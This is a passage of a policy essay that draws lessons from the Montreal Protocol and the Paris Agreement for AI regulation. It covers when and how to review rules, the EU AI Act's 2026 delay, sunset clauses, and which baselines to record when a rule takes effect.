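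The simulation combines a claim about the atmosphere with a claim about people. Scientists can test the first by running the same model with actual emissions and comparing the result with measured ozone. They have more reason to trust the model for modest ozone losses than for the sudden collapse in the tropics, which nobody has observed. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, said in Live Science's *Earth's Future* that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct" but that the basic results were clear.

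The claim about human behavior is that production would have kept growing by 3 percent a year. That rate was reasonable for the early years, since before anyone knew there would be a treaty, the RAND Corporation had forecast growth of about 3 percent a year for at least a decade. But at that rate the world would have produced about ten times as much in 2065 as in 1987. People would probably have noticed the damage and acted long before then, just as the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without a treaty.

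The simulation is therefore strong evidence that unlimited production would have been disastrous, but it does not show that the Protocol alone prevented a 67 percent loss. A fairer comparison would be with a world that acted later, which could still have been much worse off because many of these chemicals stay in the atmosphere for about a century. According to a National Academies Press text, even a limited early cut would do more in the long run than a drastic later one, and this helped bring about the Protocol.

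### Why ozone was easier than carbon

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and had enough influence to delay a treaty. Benedick recalls that negotiators found an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. But some of these companies, like DuPont, also stood to profit from selling the substitutes. An oil company has much less to gain from a rule that replaces petrol cars with electric ones.

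Substitutes also made the limits cheaper for everyone else. At the end of the 1980s, about a quarter of CFCs went into spray cans, which could use other propellants. Refrigerator owners hardly noticed when manufacturers changed the coolant. Fossil fuels, by contrast, still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them means rebuilding power stations, vehicles and factories.

Rich countries also stood to gain directly from protecting ozone. A 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. The Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and created a fund to help poorer members pay for complying, which made joining attractive even to governments that saw ozone as a rich country's problem.

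Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers. Its closest equivalent to a CFC substitute is a safeguard that blocks a model's dangerous uses but not its useful ones. However, anyone can copy a model whose weights are public, whereas CFCs have to be manufactured.

### Monitoring after the danger seems to have passed

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the Montreal Protocol had banned its production almost everywhere by 2010. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. Without those monitoring stations, the ozone layer would have recovered more slowly, and scientists would not have known the cause.

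The UN's weather and climate agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. Weather affects each year's hole, so only a long record can establish recovery. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track that recovery is disappearing. Success makes monitoring seem less urgent, but governments need monitoring to decide whether they can safely relax a rule.

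### Five-year pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement also schedules revisions, but each country writes its own. Governments review their collective progress in a global stocktake, then submit new five-year pledges about two years later. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023, when governments called on countries to move away from fossil fuels in their energy systems and to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. The next pledges were due in February 2025, and most countries missed the deadline.

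Estimates of warming in 2100 have fallen from about 3.5°C before the agreement to 2.8°C on the current path, or 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, although the agreement accounts for only part of the drop. The pledges themselves are the weakest part of the system. Enforcing them perfectly would reduce projected warming by only 0.2°C and still leave it 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal. The stocktake identifies this gap for the world as a whole but does not divide it among countries, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

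Penalties might not have solved the problem, because countries can promise less or leave. Canada had a binding target under the Kyoto Protocol and announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was set to miss the target by a wide margin. The Montreal Protocol did better partly because its members agreed on common limits and could restrict trade with non-members. Regular review helps find a gap, but someone also needs the power to close it.

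### Planned revisions and admissions of error

Climate scientists update the carbon budget every year, and the new figure causes little controversy. But people who had taken RCP8.5 for a forecast saw its retirement as an admission of error. A revision is easier to accept if people were told beforehand when it would happen, who would make it and what evidence would count.

A rule with a planned revision can still start from a mistake. The models used in Montreal were badly wrong about Antarctica, but governments had already agreed to meet in 1990, so they could correct the mistake without first arguing over whether to reopen the treaty. By contrast, the US endangerment finding was rescinded after a change of president, without any scheduled review of the evidence.

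An agency that revises a risk estimate should also explain why the number changed, because the reason affects whether the rule should change. Suppose the agency lowers its estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the estimate fell because developers added the safeguards that a rule requires, the rule is working and should stay. If it fell because new trials showed that AI helps attackers less than expected, the rule may be too strict.

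### How often to review an AI rule

The Montreal Protocol's limit of four years between reviews suited chemicals that accumulate over decades. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow between reviews at its latest growth rate and at the slower rate METR first reported.

| Time between reviews | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
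| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | 10,000 times | 120 times |

A session of the US Congress or the California legislature lasts two years. Even at the slower rate, legislators could begin a session with one generation of models in mind, and by the time they voted on a bill, AI could complete tasks eleven times as long as those it could complete at the start. The four-year figures extrapolate the two trends and are not a forecast, since either trend could slow down long before then.

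*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies review their AI controls every three or six months. Certain capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger stricter controls between reviews. Xavier has not tested the framework. Few companies could build products to a standard that might change every quarter. A regulator could instead publish new measurements every three months, reconsider companies' duties once a year and keep automatic triggers for urgent dangers.

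### Who can update the rule?

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change some provisions without a new law, which is much faster than passing one. The Commission can alter the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and add uses of AI to the high-risk list, which includes hiring and credit scoring. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Commission's powers last five years and renew automatically unless either body opposes the renewal.

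California's legislature kept more control. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but the definitions don't change unless legislators pass a bill. This protects developers from an overreaching agency, but a busy legislature can ignore the advice.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared how four American, Chinese and European AI frameworks can change. None specifies what information should lead to a change. The EU's AI Act does list factors for the Commission to consider before it adds a high-risk use, such as harm already reported, but not how much harm would be enough. Kolt and colleagues think leaving this open can be an advantage, because nobody can list every development in advance. They also want regulators to act on early warnings, such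 as interim results from tests for dangerous capabilities, when waiting could let harm spread quickly.

A complete list of triggers for revising a rule would soon be out of date. But a regulator with no stated triggers can always say that the evidence is not yet sufficient, or that it already is. A law could name a few results that require a decision within a fixed time and leave officials free to act on others.

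### Europe's delay in 2026

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. No new evidence had shown that the systems were safer than legislators had thought. Companies that had waited gained 16 more months to comply, while those that had prepared on time had spent money early. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about 22-fold in 16 months, although this growth matters less for a system that ranks job applicants than for an agent that writes software.

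The Commission had proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the same problem will return if the standards are late again. Tying the start to the standards avoids this but rewards anyone who can delay them. The original Act could have reduced the problem by including a simpler interim duty, such as keeping records, that did not need the standards.

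### Sunset clauses and rules that can loosen

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to reconsider the law, which is valuable when it rests on a forecast that may be wrong. But it also means a law can lapse simply because legislators fail to act. A US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks had wide support but lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget deadlock, and Congress did not revive it until November.

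Sunset clauses are especially risky for rules that prevent rare disasters. If the rule works, its supporters have no disaster to point to when it comes up for renewal. Legislators could reduce this risk by keeping the rule in force until an independent review is published and they have voted on renewal. They could also apply the sunset only to the most restrictive duties and keep incident reporting, which supplies the evidence for the next decision.

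A rule that can only become stricter encourages resistance at the start. Under the Paris Agreement, each pledge should go further than the last, which gives a cautious government a reason to start low. All of Xavier's automatic triggers also tighten controls. If companies know that a rule will loosen when the danger proves smaller than expected, they have less reason to fight it at first, and legislators can justify acting on weaker evidence. But a few years without harm should not be enough to loosen the rule. The regulator should require direct evidence, such as a trial showing that a model gives attackers little help even without its safeguards.

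### What to record when a rule begins

Years without an attack are weak evidence of whether a rule works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year without a rule and 0.1 percent with it. The chance of going ten years without an attack would then be about 90 percent without the rule and 99 percent with it, so an attack-free decade is only about 1.1 times as likely if the rule works. Without the rule, it would take almost 300 years for the chance of having seen no attack to fall to 5 percent.

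People will therefore have to judge the rule by events that are more common than catastrophes, and choose which ones before they know the results. The Montreal Protocol required each member to report its 1986 production within three months of joining, which gave a baseline for measuring later cuts. A record for a rule on AI and biological weapons might look like this, with invented numbers.

| What to record | Example |
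|---|---|
| Forecast without the rule | By 2028, 40% of novices using the best model without safeguards will complete a realistic laboratory task |
| Comparison | 10% complete it using only the internet |
| Expected effect | Safeguards will keep the figure for novices using the model below 15% |
| Main assumptions | Models keep improving at the current rate, and nobody publishes the weights of an equally capable one |
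| Expected burden | $20 million a year for each developer, and 1% of legitimate biology questions wrongly refused |
| Reason to tighten | More than 20% complete the task despite the safeguards |
| Reason to loosen | Two independent trials find that fewer than 15% complete it without safeguards |
| Review | A named public laboratory reports every six months, and the regulator must respond within 90 days |

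AI regulators have an advantage over the scientists who studied ozone. Newman and colleagues could only simulate a world in which CFCs were not regulated. An AI laboratory can keep a secure copy of a model without its safeguards and test it on the same tasks as the safeguarded version. It can repeat the test years later, which would separate the effect of the safeguards from changes in the models.

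Trials cannot show how many people try to build a weapon. Companies could help estimate that number by recording how often their safeguards block serious attempts, although some of those attempts would have failed anyway and some attackers will use other models. Comparing places with and without the rule would help less than it does for most policies, because a developer that adds a safeguard for California will often use it everywhere.
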